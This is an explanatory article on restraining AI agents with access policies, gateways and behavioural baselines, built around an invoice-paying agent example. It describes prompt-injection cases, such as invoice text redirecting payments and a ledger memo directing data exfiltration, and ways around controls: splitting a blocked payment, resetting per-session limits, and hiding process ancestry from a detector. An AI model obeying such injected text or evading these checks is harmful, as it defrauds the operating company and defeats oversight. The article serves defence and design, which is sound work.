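# Access rules and anomaly detection for individual AI agents

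## Agents, tool calls, access rules and baselines

An AI agent is a language model, together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software, that works on a task in several steps. Companies use agents to read files, answer customers, change software and move money. An agent can do damage if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it, and there are two ways to restrain it from outside. Access rules state which actions a given agent may take, and a program blocks the rest. Anomaly detection compares the agent's present behaviour with a record of past behaviour and raises an alarm when the difference is large.

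Access rules and anomaly detection were in use long before AI agents. Administrators wrote permissions for employees and programs, and banks watched accounts for unusual spending. AI agents are new in that they choose their actions while they run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent with a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources known in advance. An agent interprets a goal, picks among tools, and lets what it has just read influence what it does next. The number of tools available to agents is also growing. The same review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to outside software. A growing share of those tools take actions.

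### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and the software around it turns that text into action. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop to complete a task the user has stated in ordinary language. The surrounding software gives the model its instructions, the task and a description of each available tool. The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. The software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then outputs either another call or a final message, which ends the run (one execution of an agent on one task, from request to finish).

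Take an agent that handles supplier invoices for a company. It has four tools:

- `fetch_invoice` retrieves an invoice from the accounting system.
- `match_order` compares the invoice with the purchase order that the company placed.
- `request_approval` sends the invoice to a manager and returns the manager's decision.
- `schedule_payment` instructs the bank to pay a given amount to a given payee on a given date.

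In an ordinary run, the agent receives a task to process invoice 2291. The run produces the following trace, an ordered record of the agent's tool calls with their arguments and results.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `fetch_invoice` | invoice 2291 | Halden Paper, $1,840, order 7714, due 30 June |
| 2 | `match_order` | invoice 2291, order 7714 | amounts and quantities agree |
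| 3 | `request_approval` | invoice 2291, $1,840 | manager approves |
| 4 | `schedule_payment` | Halden Paper, $1,840, 30 June | bank confirms the date |

The software does not fix the order of these steps. If the quantities in step 2 disagreed, the model might fetch the invoice again, ask the manager about the discrepancy, or stop. Two harmless runs of the same agent can therefore leave different traces, which complicates any description of its normal behavior.

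### Why the tool call is the place to check

The invoice agent can reach any conclusion about invoice 2291, but no money moves until it calls `schedule_payment`. Surapani and colleagues therefore take the moment of the tool call as their basic unit of analysis. They appeal to complete mediation, an old principle of computer security under which a system checks every access at the point of use instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start. The program that does the checking is called a gateway. It sits between the agent and its tools and receives every call, so it can both block calls that break the rules and record all calls as data for anomaly detection.

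An operator could instead write "never pay more than $5,000" into the agent's instructions. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal on Cloudflare's blog, argues that such instructions help shape behaviour but do not enforce anything, because an attacker can manipulate the model through the data it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly argue that if a model refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows, and nobody can prove in advance that it will always refuse. A gateway that compares a number with a limit gives the same answer every time.

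Silverlock also recommends that the log of an agent's activity come from the components that enforce the rules rather than from the model's own account, because text that misleads the agent into taking wrong actions can also make its account of them false.

However, Christodorescu and colleagues warn that enforcing rules only at the tool call can leave gaps. Their clearest example is an agent that operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. The same click may open a help page or submit a payment, so a rule about clicks makes little sense. They point to ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce, where the meaning of the action is visible. Silverlock adds that the network needs rules as well, because even perfect control over an agent's declared tools achieves little if the agent can open its own connection to the internet. The invoice agent is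 an easy case in both respects because it has four tools whose names describe what they do and no general-purpose browser or messaging tool.

### Access rules

An access policy is the set of rules for which tool calls a given agent may make and under what conditions. The vocabulary comes from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) describes a subject that asks to perform an operation on an object. The subject can be a person or something else, such as an autonomous service. When the invoice agent asks to schedule a payment from the company's bank account, the agent is the subject, scheduling is the operation and the account is the object.

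Least privilege is the principle that a policy should give an agent only the permissions its work requires. The invoice agent has to schedule payments, but it doesn't need to read the payroll or change a supplier's bank details. Under default deny, the gateway blocks any call that matches no rule. This makes mistakes in the policy easier to notice. If the policy's author forgets a permission, legitimate work stops and someone complains. If the policy instead allows everything except a list of prohibitions, a forgotten prohibition lets harmful calls through, and nobody has a reason to notice during normal use.

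There are two common models for deciding who gets which permission. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns subjects to those roles, so that the invoice agent might hold the role "accounts payable" and with it the right to use all four tools. Attribute-based access control decides each request from attributes of the subject, the object and the circumstances, such as the time of day. An attribute-based rule might permit `schedule_payment` only if the amount is at most $5,000 and the invoice has an approval on record. (The syntax in which operators write such rules varies.)

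Hu and colleagues regard role-based control as in some ways a special case of attribute-based control, with the role as the only attribute. They also write that administrators who try to express many conditions through roles alone end up creating numerous narrow roles with few members each, a problem known as role explosion. An agent's permissions often depend on the arguments of a single call, which roles are poorly suited to express. With roles alone, the company would need one role for payments under $5,000 with approval, another for payments at the end of the quarter, and so on.

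Both models depend on the gateway identifying which agent is calling. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal in its glossary as the entity that receives an authorisation and the unit of accountability. If three agents share one set of credentials, the gateway treats them as one principal, so a rule meant for the invoice agent applies to all three.

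### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack that makes outside enforcement most necessary. In a prompt injection, the agent reads material containing text that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a dishonest supplier might write on an invoice that its bank details have changed and that the reader should pay a different account at once. The model receives this text through `fetch_invoice`, in the same stream as the company's own instructions, and may act on it.

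Operators cannot solve the problem by having the model ignore everything it finds while working on a task. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation also changes what an agent does, and the agent has to follow it to use the tool. They distinguish a harmful injection from a useful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have trouble establishing where text came from.

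Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation. The supplier has no authority to order a payment from the company's account, but the injected line lets the supplier use the agent's authority to do so. A policy should therefore treat the model's output as a request to be judged, whatever reasoning led to it. Silverlock describes a case similar to the invoice agent. A nightly accounting agent reads a ledger memo containing planted instructions to attach the full account history to a support case with an outside payment processor. In the proposed design, the gateway refuses because it withdrew access to the support tool before it let any protected data reach the model. The example illustrates a design and is not a test result, but it shows why the refusal need not depend on the model detecting the injection.

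### Comparing new behaviour with a reference

*Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) defines its subject as finding patterns in data that do not conform to expected behaviour. According to *Anomaly Detection in Business Process Runtime Behavior* (2017), a review of methods for monitoring business processes, detectors typically derive the expected behaviour from past data and treat whatever doesn't match it as anomalous. The review adds that normal behaviour is hard to define where the border between normal and anomalous behaviour is vague.

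Anomaly detection compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline, which describes what is normal. An own-history baseline is built from the same agent's past runs, while a pooled baseline draws on many agents or workloads. The invoice agent's own-history baseline might list the payees it has paid, the usual range of amounts, the number of payments on a typical day and the usual order of its four calls. A run that called `schedule_payment` without first calling `match_order` would then stand out.

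A mismatch with the baseline shows only that behaviour is unusual. For example, the first invoice from a new supplier is unusual but harmless. The comparison can also miss fraud that was already happening when the company recorded the baseline, because that fraud looks normal.

Unusual behaviour also takes several forms, and a detector built for one can miss another. In *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020), a survey of methods for series of measurements, there are three:

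- A point anomaly is a single value far from the rest. For the invoice agent this could be one payment of $480,000 among payments of a few thousand.
- A contextual anomaly is normal in one setting and odd in another, such as a quarter-end volume of payments in the middle of a quiet month.
- A collective anomaly is a sequence whose members are each ordinary. The survey's example is a bank customer who sometimes withdraws $500 and then does so every day for a week.

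According to the survey, some methods that find point anomalies miss the other kinds entirely. This matters in practice because the 2017 review found that most existing work on business processes concentrated on point anomalies.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors score each run by its distance from the baseline and flag the runs whose score exceeds a threshold. To measure how well a detector works, testers need runs they already know to be harmful or harmless, usually because they staged the attacks themselves. Suppose a test contains 1,000 runs of the invoice agent, 20 of them harmful, and the detector flags 16 of the harmful runs and 49 of the harmless ones.

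| Measure | Definition | Value in this test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also "recall") | share of harmful runs that the detector flags | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless runs that the detector flags | 49 / 980 = 5% |
| Precision | share of flagged runs that are harmful | 16 / 65 ≈ 25% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) | ≈ 0.38 |

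Three out of four alarms in this test are false, even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, and precision falls further as attacks become rarer. F1 combines precision and detection rate in a single number that stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flagged all 1,000 runs would have a detection rate of 100% but a precision of 2%, so its F1 would be about 0.04. Accuracy would be misleading because a detector that never flagged anything would still classify 98% of the runs correctly.

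Unlike these figures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a random harmful run scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. If three harmful runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and four harmless runs score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful run scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it includes performance at thresholds that no operator would choose, such as one that flags a third of all harmless runs, so a high value does not guarantee a useful detection rate at a tolerable number of false alarms.

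### What a rule catches and what a baseline catches

Suppose the invoice agent's policy forbids payments above $5,000. If an injected instruction makes the agent try to pay $60,000, the gateway blocks the call before any money moves. This works from the first day because the rule doesn't depend on a record of the agent's past behavior.

Now suppose the agent schedules fifty payments of $1,900 in one afternoon to a payee it has never paid before. Each payment is below the limit and has an approval on record, because a busy manager clicked through the requests without reading them, a habit that Silverlock predicts wherever people have to approve a long stream of mostly harmless actions. The policy permits all fifty calls, and $95,000 leaves the account. The unfamiliar payee and the burst of payments both depart from the agent's own-history baseline. The unfamiliar payee alone would be weak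 evidence, since companies often take on new suppliers, but the two together are well outside what this agent has done before.

The company could also write a rule against this pattern, such as a daily cap on payments to any new payee, but it would have to think of the pattern first. Authorisation has a recognised weakness against harm that comes from a combination of permitted steps. Surapani and colleagues list among their threats an agent that combines permitted read access with a tool that sends data out, and they name limits on aggregation as one of the main gaps still open.

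A baseline does not require anyone to foresee the particular attack, but it does need a past worth comparing with, and usually some new behaviour, before it can flag anything. A dozen payments may already be with the bank by the time the burst is clear. Silverlock argues that anomaly detection tuned for human activity may react too slowly to an agent that can read a table and send it elsewhere within moments. The same fifty payments would also appear if the company had just taken on a supplier with a backlog of small invoices, so someone has to investigate the alarm before calling it fraud.

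## Knowing which agent acted

A gateway uses the caller's identity to find its access policy, and a detector uses it to find the caller's history. If two agents share a credential (the key or token that a program presents to show who it is), both lookups go wrong. Suppose the company that runs the invoice agent also has a refund agent, which uses the same `schedule_payment` tool to return money to customers. To save time, an administrator gives both agents one credential. The gateway now treats both as a single caller with their combined permissions. The refund agent needs access to customer records, so the invoice agent now has it too, and an instruction planted in a supplier's invoice can make the invoice agent read them.

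Their histories also merge, which hides most of what would make a fraud stand out. Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 payments a day, mostly to familiar suppliers, and the refund agent makes 300, mostly to customers it has never paid before. Fifty fraudulent payments from the invoice agent to one unknown payee would more than triple its daily count. In the merged record, they would raise the count from 320 to 370, or about 16%, and an unknown payee would not be unusual. A detector might still flag fifty equal payments to one payee.

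NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes it as common for people to hand their own credentials to agents. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

Suppose a clerk named Dana asks the invoice agent to pay invoice 2291. The log entry for the payment depends on how the agent is authorized to make it.

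| Source of authority | Caller in the log | Missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | `invoice-agent` | that Dana asked |
| Dana's login | `dana` | that an agent acted at all |
| A token that Dana delegated | `invoice-agent`, for `dana` | whether Dana wanted this particular payment |
| A shared service account | `finance-service` | which agent acted, and for whom |
| Authority passed to a sub-agent, with no chain recorded | `payment-agent` | the invoice agent and Dana |

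An agent's own identity is enough for a job that runs every night on a schedule, because no individual requests each run. How reliably that identity can be proven depends on the type of credential. NIST points out that a static API key does not prove identity, since anyone who obtains the key can use it, and that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Silverlock's design instead uses a short-lived token bound to a second key, which the software around the model holds. Someone who copies the token can't use it without that key, which the model never receives.

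Running the agent under Dana's login is the worst option for a baseline, because it mixes her own clicks with the agent's calls in one history. It is also convenient, and NIST describes it as a common way to run agents on employees' computers. Delegation avoids the problem by naming both parties. The token in Silverlock's proposal identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the task, so an investigator can look up what the invoice agent did, or what anyone did on Dana's behalf. The token cannot show that Dana intended a given call, since a call triggered by an injected instruction would carry the same token.

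A service account is an account for software instead of a person, and several programs often share one. Surapani and colleagues want a system to establish under whose authority a call is made, for what task and through which chain of delegation. The account name shows none of this. Investigators may be able to reconstruct part of it from timestamps and network addresses, but these reveal little when two agents run on the same server.

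The remaining case is a sub-agent, a second agent that carries out part of the first agent's task. If the invoice agent simply hands over its own token, the log names the invoice agent and the sub-agent disappears. If the sub-agent uses its own credential, the log names only the sub-agent. Silverlock describes how an existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, can preserve the chain. A token service takes the incoming token and issues a new one, which can carry narrower rights and a list of the parties involved:

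```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the person whose authority the agents use. The outer `act` ("actor") identifies the agent that is calling now, and the inner one identifies the agent that called before it. The log has to store the whole structure, because an entry with only the outer actor would again omit the invoice agent.

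Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge when several agents work together. Silverlock considers an agent that serves a team in which Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not. If the agent answers Bob using material it retrieved for Alice, the log may correctly name Bob as the person asking, even though the answer rests on Alice's authority. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this problem from end to end. The proposed design avoids it by fixing one authority for each run before the run starts.

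### Attributes and rules in Microsoft Entra

Once an agent has its own identity, a company can attach attributes to it that attribute-based rules can use. Microsoft's security guidance describes how this works in Entra, its directory and sign-in service. An agent requests a token from Entra whenever it needs to reach a resource such as a mailbox or an accounting system. A component called Conditional Access checks the company's policies, and Entra issues or refuses the token.

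The guidance gives the example of an attribute called `AgentApprovalStatus`, with values such as `New`, `In_Review` and `Finance_Approved`. The company could label the invoice agent `Finance_Approved` and write a policy that lets only agents with that label get tokens for the accounting system. When it later approves another finance agent, it can add the label to that agent without changing the policy. Without attributes, a policy can target only all agents, individual agents by their identifiers, or groups of agents created from the same template. Microsoft argues that these options do not scale to many agents.

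Microsoft warns that an agent without attributes, such as a new or unclassified one, receives the same access controls as a fully vetted agent because nothing distinguishes them. Entra also allows every token request from an agent by default, so a policy that blocks only agents marked `In_Review` lets an unlabelled agent through. Microsoft's guidance calls for at least one policy that blocks every agent except those with a specific approval label, such as `Finance_Approved`. Such a policy also blocks unlabelled agents.

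Some systems accept only user accounts, so Entra can also give an agent a user account, paired one to one with its agent identity. Conditional Access treats the two as separate principals, so a policy for one does not cover the other. An administrator who restricts the invoice agent's identity could leave its user account unrestricted. The agent may also appear in the logs under two names, and whoever builds its baseline has to combine the records for both.

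Microsoft requires each agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's continued use, and recommends a separate owner for technical operations and incidents. These roles identify whom to alert when an alarm is raised, but neither they nor the approval label determines whether a particular payment was acceptable. Conditional Access controls whether the agent gets a token for the accounting system, but enforcing a $5,000 payment limit still requires a gateway that reads the arguments of the call.

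### Unregistered agents and a case of mistaken attribution

Entra can apply policies only to registered agents, but employees also run agents that their IT department never approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents Agent Detector, a program for detecting such agents on Windows computers. It looks for software that communicates with a language model and combines this with other evidence, such as whether the software also runs shell commands. Canale and Soulis tested it on one workstation.

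The test consisted of short staged episodes. Twelve contained synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection open to a model provider while running harmless commands. Nine contained ordinary work. Three of these were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI, such as a software package registry. Three further episodes contained AI components that were not agents, and Canale and Soulis scored those separately. In each episode the test bench started the programs, waited 8 seconds and then observed them for 24. The results below are for a standard user account, and an episode counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in at least three of five repetitions.

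| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless episodes flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for script interpreters | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The behavioural rules matched programs that had an encrypted web connection and a shell running under them. They flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. Agent Detector could tell the twins from the agents because it also checked which service the program was connected to.

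Its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. With only twelve agents, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 74% to 100%, and the detector caught two of the twelve in only three of five repetitions. With administrator rights, it found eleven. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same test bench. The bench scanned each agent within seconds of its start, whereas the deployed version scans once an hour. For providers that share network addresses with other services, the detector could identify a connection for at most five minutes. In a separate experiment with an agent that connected only intermittently, the detector saw the agent in 15 of 40 scans.

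The attribution error occurred in a first run of the bench, which an AI coding agent was operating. One episode started a tool server, and Agent Detector assigned that server to the coding agent. To assign a tool server, it searches upward through the process tree (the record of which program started which) and picks the nearest program that communicates with a language model. The coding agent was an ancestor of the server, so Canale and Soulis call the attribution correct for the machine but wrong for the experiment. They fixed the problem by starting each episode through a small launcher that exits immediately, which leaves the episode's programs without a running ancestor.

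They add that a scan in normal use would never have the test bench as an ancestor. Similar confusion is still likely wherever one agent starts another, because the process tree shows which program started the server but may not show whose task the server is working on. Their fix also shows how easily this evidence can be lost, since if an agent started its own tools through such a launcher, the detector would see a tool server but couldn't trace it to an owner.

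User accounts have a related weakness. Agent Detector shows employees a notice about unapproved agents and logs each acknowledgement under the employee's account. Canale and Soulis concede that any program running as the employee could write the same entry, so the entry proves only that code ran under that account, not that the employee read the notice.

### What counts as the same agent

Even a correct name doesn't show whether the agent has changed. An agent's behaviour depends on its model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and a company can change any of these in an afternoon.

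In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a strict test that identifies an agent by a cryptographic fingerprint of its program and requires a mathematical proof that the running program matches it. A key proves only that the caller has it, so someone could replace the code behind it without anyone noticing. The drawback for anomaly detection is that every small correction to the program creates a new agent with no history. The test also misses updates to a model that runs on a provider's servers, because they don't change the fingerprint of the local program.

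*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and checked again at every critical operation. Silverlock goes further in one respect, defining an agent as a single run. Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential can be used, but a baseline of an agent's normal behavior needs an identifier that persists across runs.

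NIST has not settled how to identify AI agents. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should be fixed or depend on the task, and how policies should change when an agent gains new tools. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, NIST published ten principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, with a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology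 do not fully meet all ten, and it plans a practice guide with worked implementations.

The best way to support both access rules and baselines is to keep two identifiers for each agent. The agent's name should stay the same when the agent changes, so that permissions and responsibility have a stable owner. A second identifier should change whenever the configuration does, so that nobody unknowingly compares runs of different configurations.

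### A configuration record for each trace

Each trace should therefore carry a record of the agent's configuration when the run started. Suppose that on 15 June someone edits the invoice agent's instructions to require a second approval for any supplier whose bank details have changed. The records for one run before the edit and one after it might look like this:

| Field | Run on 12 June | Run on 16 June |
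|---|---|---|
| Run | `2291-1` | `2304-1` |
| Agent | `invoice-agent` | `invoice-agent` |
| Acting for | `dana` | `dana` |
| Calling agent | none | none |
| Model | version of 3 March | version of 3 March |
| Instructions | `8c1f` | `e07a` |
| Tools | four tools, `51d9` | four tools, `51d9` |
| Permissions | policy 12 | policy 12 |
| Surrounding software | build 41 | build 41 |
| Configuration | `a3b7` | `9d20` |

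The four-character codes are shortened fingerprints, which change if anyone edits the underlying text. The last row combines the five rows above it. The record should include the surrounding software because a change in how it retries failed calls, for example, would alter the traces even if the model and instructions stayed the same. The company should also store the full instructions and tool descriptions separately, so that a reviewer who sees a changed fingerprint can find out what changed.

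Like the activity log, the record should come from the components around the model. The gateway can supply the tools and the policy, and the software that calls the model can supply the instructions and the model version. If the company requests a model by a general name that the provider can point to a newer version, the record should contain the version that answered. If the provider doesn't disclose the version, the company should mark it "unknown", because a change in the model would then show up only in the agent's behaviour.

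After the edit, some traces contain two calls to `request_approval` instead of one. Without the record, a detector would flag a new pattern and an investigator would have to work out whether an attacker had caused it. The record lets the investigator see that the instructions changed on 15 June and check who approved the edit. The company can then decide which earlier runs still belong in the baseline.

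The company can also use the record to spot a problem before the agent's behaviour changes. Canale and Soulis point out that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists modifying an agent's configuration as a technique. If the tools fingerprint changed overnight and nobody at the company had edited a tool, someone may have tampered with a tool's description. The company could investigate before the agent handled another invoice.

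## Writing access rules for one agent and enforcing them

Each rule in an agent's access policy has to identify the agent and the tool, state any conditions on the arguments, and give the effect when all of these match.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells AgentCore Gateway, which enforces such rules. The policy service became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that developers can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. A Cedar rule starts with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`, followed by a scope that specifies the principal, the action and the resource, and then an optional condition.

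AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of $500 or less. The published rule limits the amount with `context.input.amount < 500`, where `context.input` holds the arguments of the call. The gateway would therefore refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. This mistake is harmless, and John would soon report it, but a gateway enforces a rule as written even when its author meant something else. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy itself.

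### A policy for the invoice agent

The following policy gives the invoice agent its four tools. It is written in Cedar, with shorter identifiers than AgentCore uses.

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action in [Action::"fetch_invoice",
             Action::"match_order",
             Action::"request_approval"],
  resource
);

permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"schedule_payment",
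  resource
) when { context.input.amount <= 5000 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"schedule_payment",
  resource
) when { context.input.payee == "Orrin Freight" };
```

The first rule covers the tools that move no money, and the second allows payments of up to $5,000. The third stops every agent from paying Orrin Freight, a supplier the company is in a dispute with. The gateway blocks a call if any `forbid` rule matches it. Otherwise, it allows the call if at least one `permit` rule matches and blocks it if none does.

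| Call to `schedule_payment` | Matching `permit` | Matching `forbid` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Paper, $1,840, 30 June | second rule | none | allowed |
| Halden Paper, $60,000, 30 June | none | none | blocked by default |
| Orrin Freight, $900, 30 June | second rule | third rule | blocked by the third rule |

The order of the rules makes no difference. If a colleague later adds a rule that permits all payments under $1,000, the gateway still blocks the payment to Orrin Freight.

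AgentCore has a `LOG_ONLY` mode for testing a new policy. According to AWS, the gateway in this mode evaluates each call and records the decision without enforcing it. The company could run the invoice policy in this mode for a few weeks, review the calls the policy would have blocked, and then switch to `ENFORCE`.

### What the agent is told when a call is blocked

The company may want a person to decide on calls that are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly forbidden. Cedar has no third effect for this, so the invoice agent needs a separate `request_approval` tool. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language with three outcomes: allow, deny and pause. A pause means a rule would allow the call but a requirement, such as a review, hasn't been met. The call doesn't run in the meantime.

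The gateway's error message affects what the agent does next. Jinno reports in *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* that when AgentCore blocks a tool call, it returns an error stating that policy enforcement did not allow the call. An agent that receives only this may try again with small variations. But if the message explains that the invoice agent's $60,000 payment exceeded a $5,000 limit, the agent may split the payment into twelve parts, each of which the policy permits. It would be better to tell the agent to stop and refer the invoice to a manager, and to record in the log which rule blocked the call.

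### Five levels of privilege

The $5,000 limit restricts the arguments of a call. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can limit an agent's privilege.

| Level | What the company limits | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | which tools appear in the list the model receives | the tool that changes a supplier's bank details is not in the list |
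| Invocation | whether the agent may call a tool at all in this run | the agent may call `schedule_payment` only in runs that accounts staff started |
| Arguments | which values the call may contain | the amount is at most $5,000 |
| Returned data | what the tool's result contains | `fetch_invoice` returns the payee, amount and due date but no free-text notes |
| Delegation | what the agent can pass to a sub-agent | a sub-agent that checks orders gets `match_order` but not `schedule_payment` |

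Hiding a tool is simple and makes the agent less likely to try to use it. According to AWS, when an agent asks AgentCore's gateway for the available tools, the gateway leaves out those that its policies deny. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tools as the agent's standing authority and argues that high-risk tools should appear only when the task requires and authorises them. For the invoice agent, `schedule_payment` could stay hidden until a manager has approved the invoice.

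An agent may still have several permitted tools for the same job, some more powerful than others. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models in 544 scenarios to see whether labelling tools with their privilege makes agents choose less powerful ones. Labels alone often only delayed the move to a more powerful tool, particularly after another tool had failed. They worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. The paper recommends using labels in addition to outside enforcement, because the model still chooses the tool.

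Limits on returned data also make prompt injection harder. If `fetch_invoice` leaves out the notes on an invoice, a dishonest supplier has to hide instructions in fields such as the name or date, which the tool can check more easily.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The policy above permits a payment of $1,840 whether or not a manager approved it, which is a serious omission. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, and InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) notes that the same request always gets the same answer, regardless of what came before. A call to pay Halden Paper $1,840 is identical before and after the approval, so no condition on that call alone can distinguish the two cases. Adding an argument such as `approved: true` wouldn't help, because the model itself would fill it in.

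Some other component therefore has to remember the approval. It could store the approval in a database and supply it to Cedar as an attribute of the invoice. Alternatively, the policy language can refer to the agent's earlier calls directly. AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, for this purpose in 2026. The following rule adapts an example about selling shares from AWS's *Temporal policies*:

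```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"schedule_payment",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 5000
} when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"request_approval"::response{
    input.payee: context.input.payee,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The new clause requires that a call to `request_approval` for the same payee and amount returned an approval within the past 24 hours. The new rule has to replace the second rule of the earlier policy, because the old rule would still permit payments without approval. The company also has to add the payee to the arguments of `request_approval`, which currently takes only the invoice number and the amount. Otherwise the rule could compare only amounts, and an approval of $1,840 for Halden Paper would permit a payment of $1,840 to anyone.

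Dogwood can also add up amounts over time, which would help with the earlier example of fifty payments of $1,900. But a rule that counts only completed transfers can let an agent exceed its limit. Suppose an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a total limit of $5,000. The rule would allow all three because none has completed yet, whereas a rule that adds up requested transfers would block the third. InfoQ reports that the two versions differ by a single word.

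Another gap in AgentCore's implementation is that it keeps a separate history for each session and lets the caller choose the session's identifier. If the invoice agent starts a new session for each invoice, every payment begins a new total and the limit never applies. AWS acknowledges that its rate limits work only within a session. A daily limit across all the agent's runs would need a shared session or a counter stored elsewhere.

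Rules about history also make the policy harder to check in advance. AWS has tools that use automated reasoning to find Cedar rules that are too permissive or can never match, but these tools do not work on conditions about past events. This limitation matters because Christodorescu and colleagues consider formal analysis the key to understanding how each added rule changes an agent's overall privilege.

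### Agenra and permissions that run out

The Dogwood rule checks only whether an approval exists. After one approval for $1,900, the agent could pay the same supplier $1,900 several times within 24 hours. Agenra prevents this by making calls use up permissions and approvals.

The main example in Shivakumar and colleagues is an agent that has to send the public parts of a confidential report to a colleague, Alice, at most once. The check works as follows:

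1. Before the agent starts, the application installs the rules. The text of the email must come from `Sanitize`, a function that keeps only approved fields, and the recipient must be the address that a particular directory lookup returns. The agent may send one email.
2. The agent reads the report, runs `Sanitize` and looks up Alice. Agenra stores each result and gives the agent a reference to it, called a handle.
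3. The agent asks to send an email and passes the handles for the text and the address. Agenra retrieves the stored values itself, so the agent cannot submit the confidential report and claim that it is the public version.
4. If every check passes, Agenra deducts the one permitted email from the quota and then runs the mail tool.

The deduction stands even if the mail tool reports an error, because the email may have been sent anyway. Deducting first also makes sense for payments, but a harmless failure can then stop legitimate work until someone grants a new permission.

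For the invoice agent, a similar policy could require that the payee's bank account come from the company's supplier directory. A false account number on an invoice would then have no effect, even if the model tried to use it. The policy could also require approval of the exact call. In Agenra, such an approval is valid once and covers particular stored values. If the agent fetches the invoice again, it needs a new approval even if nothing on the invoice changed. This prevents values from being swapped after approval, but it sends more requests to a manager who already approves too many without reading them.

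Widening a permission in such a policy can block legitimate work and also allow duplicate actions. Suppose the invoice agent has two permissions, the first for one payment to Brook Tools and the second for one payment to Halden Paper. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so a payment to Halden Paper now uses up the first one. The agent can no longer pay Brook Tools, but it can pay Halden Paper a second time. Shivakumar and colleagues demonstrate the problem with file deletions.

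The part of Agenra that makes these decisions is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. Under stated assumptions, Shivakumar and colleagues prove that:

- every call the core allows has the required permissions, and no permission is used more often than its quota;
- an address that came from a lookup came from the designated one;
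- an argument with a required origin has that origin;
- a single-use approval authorises at most one call.

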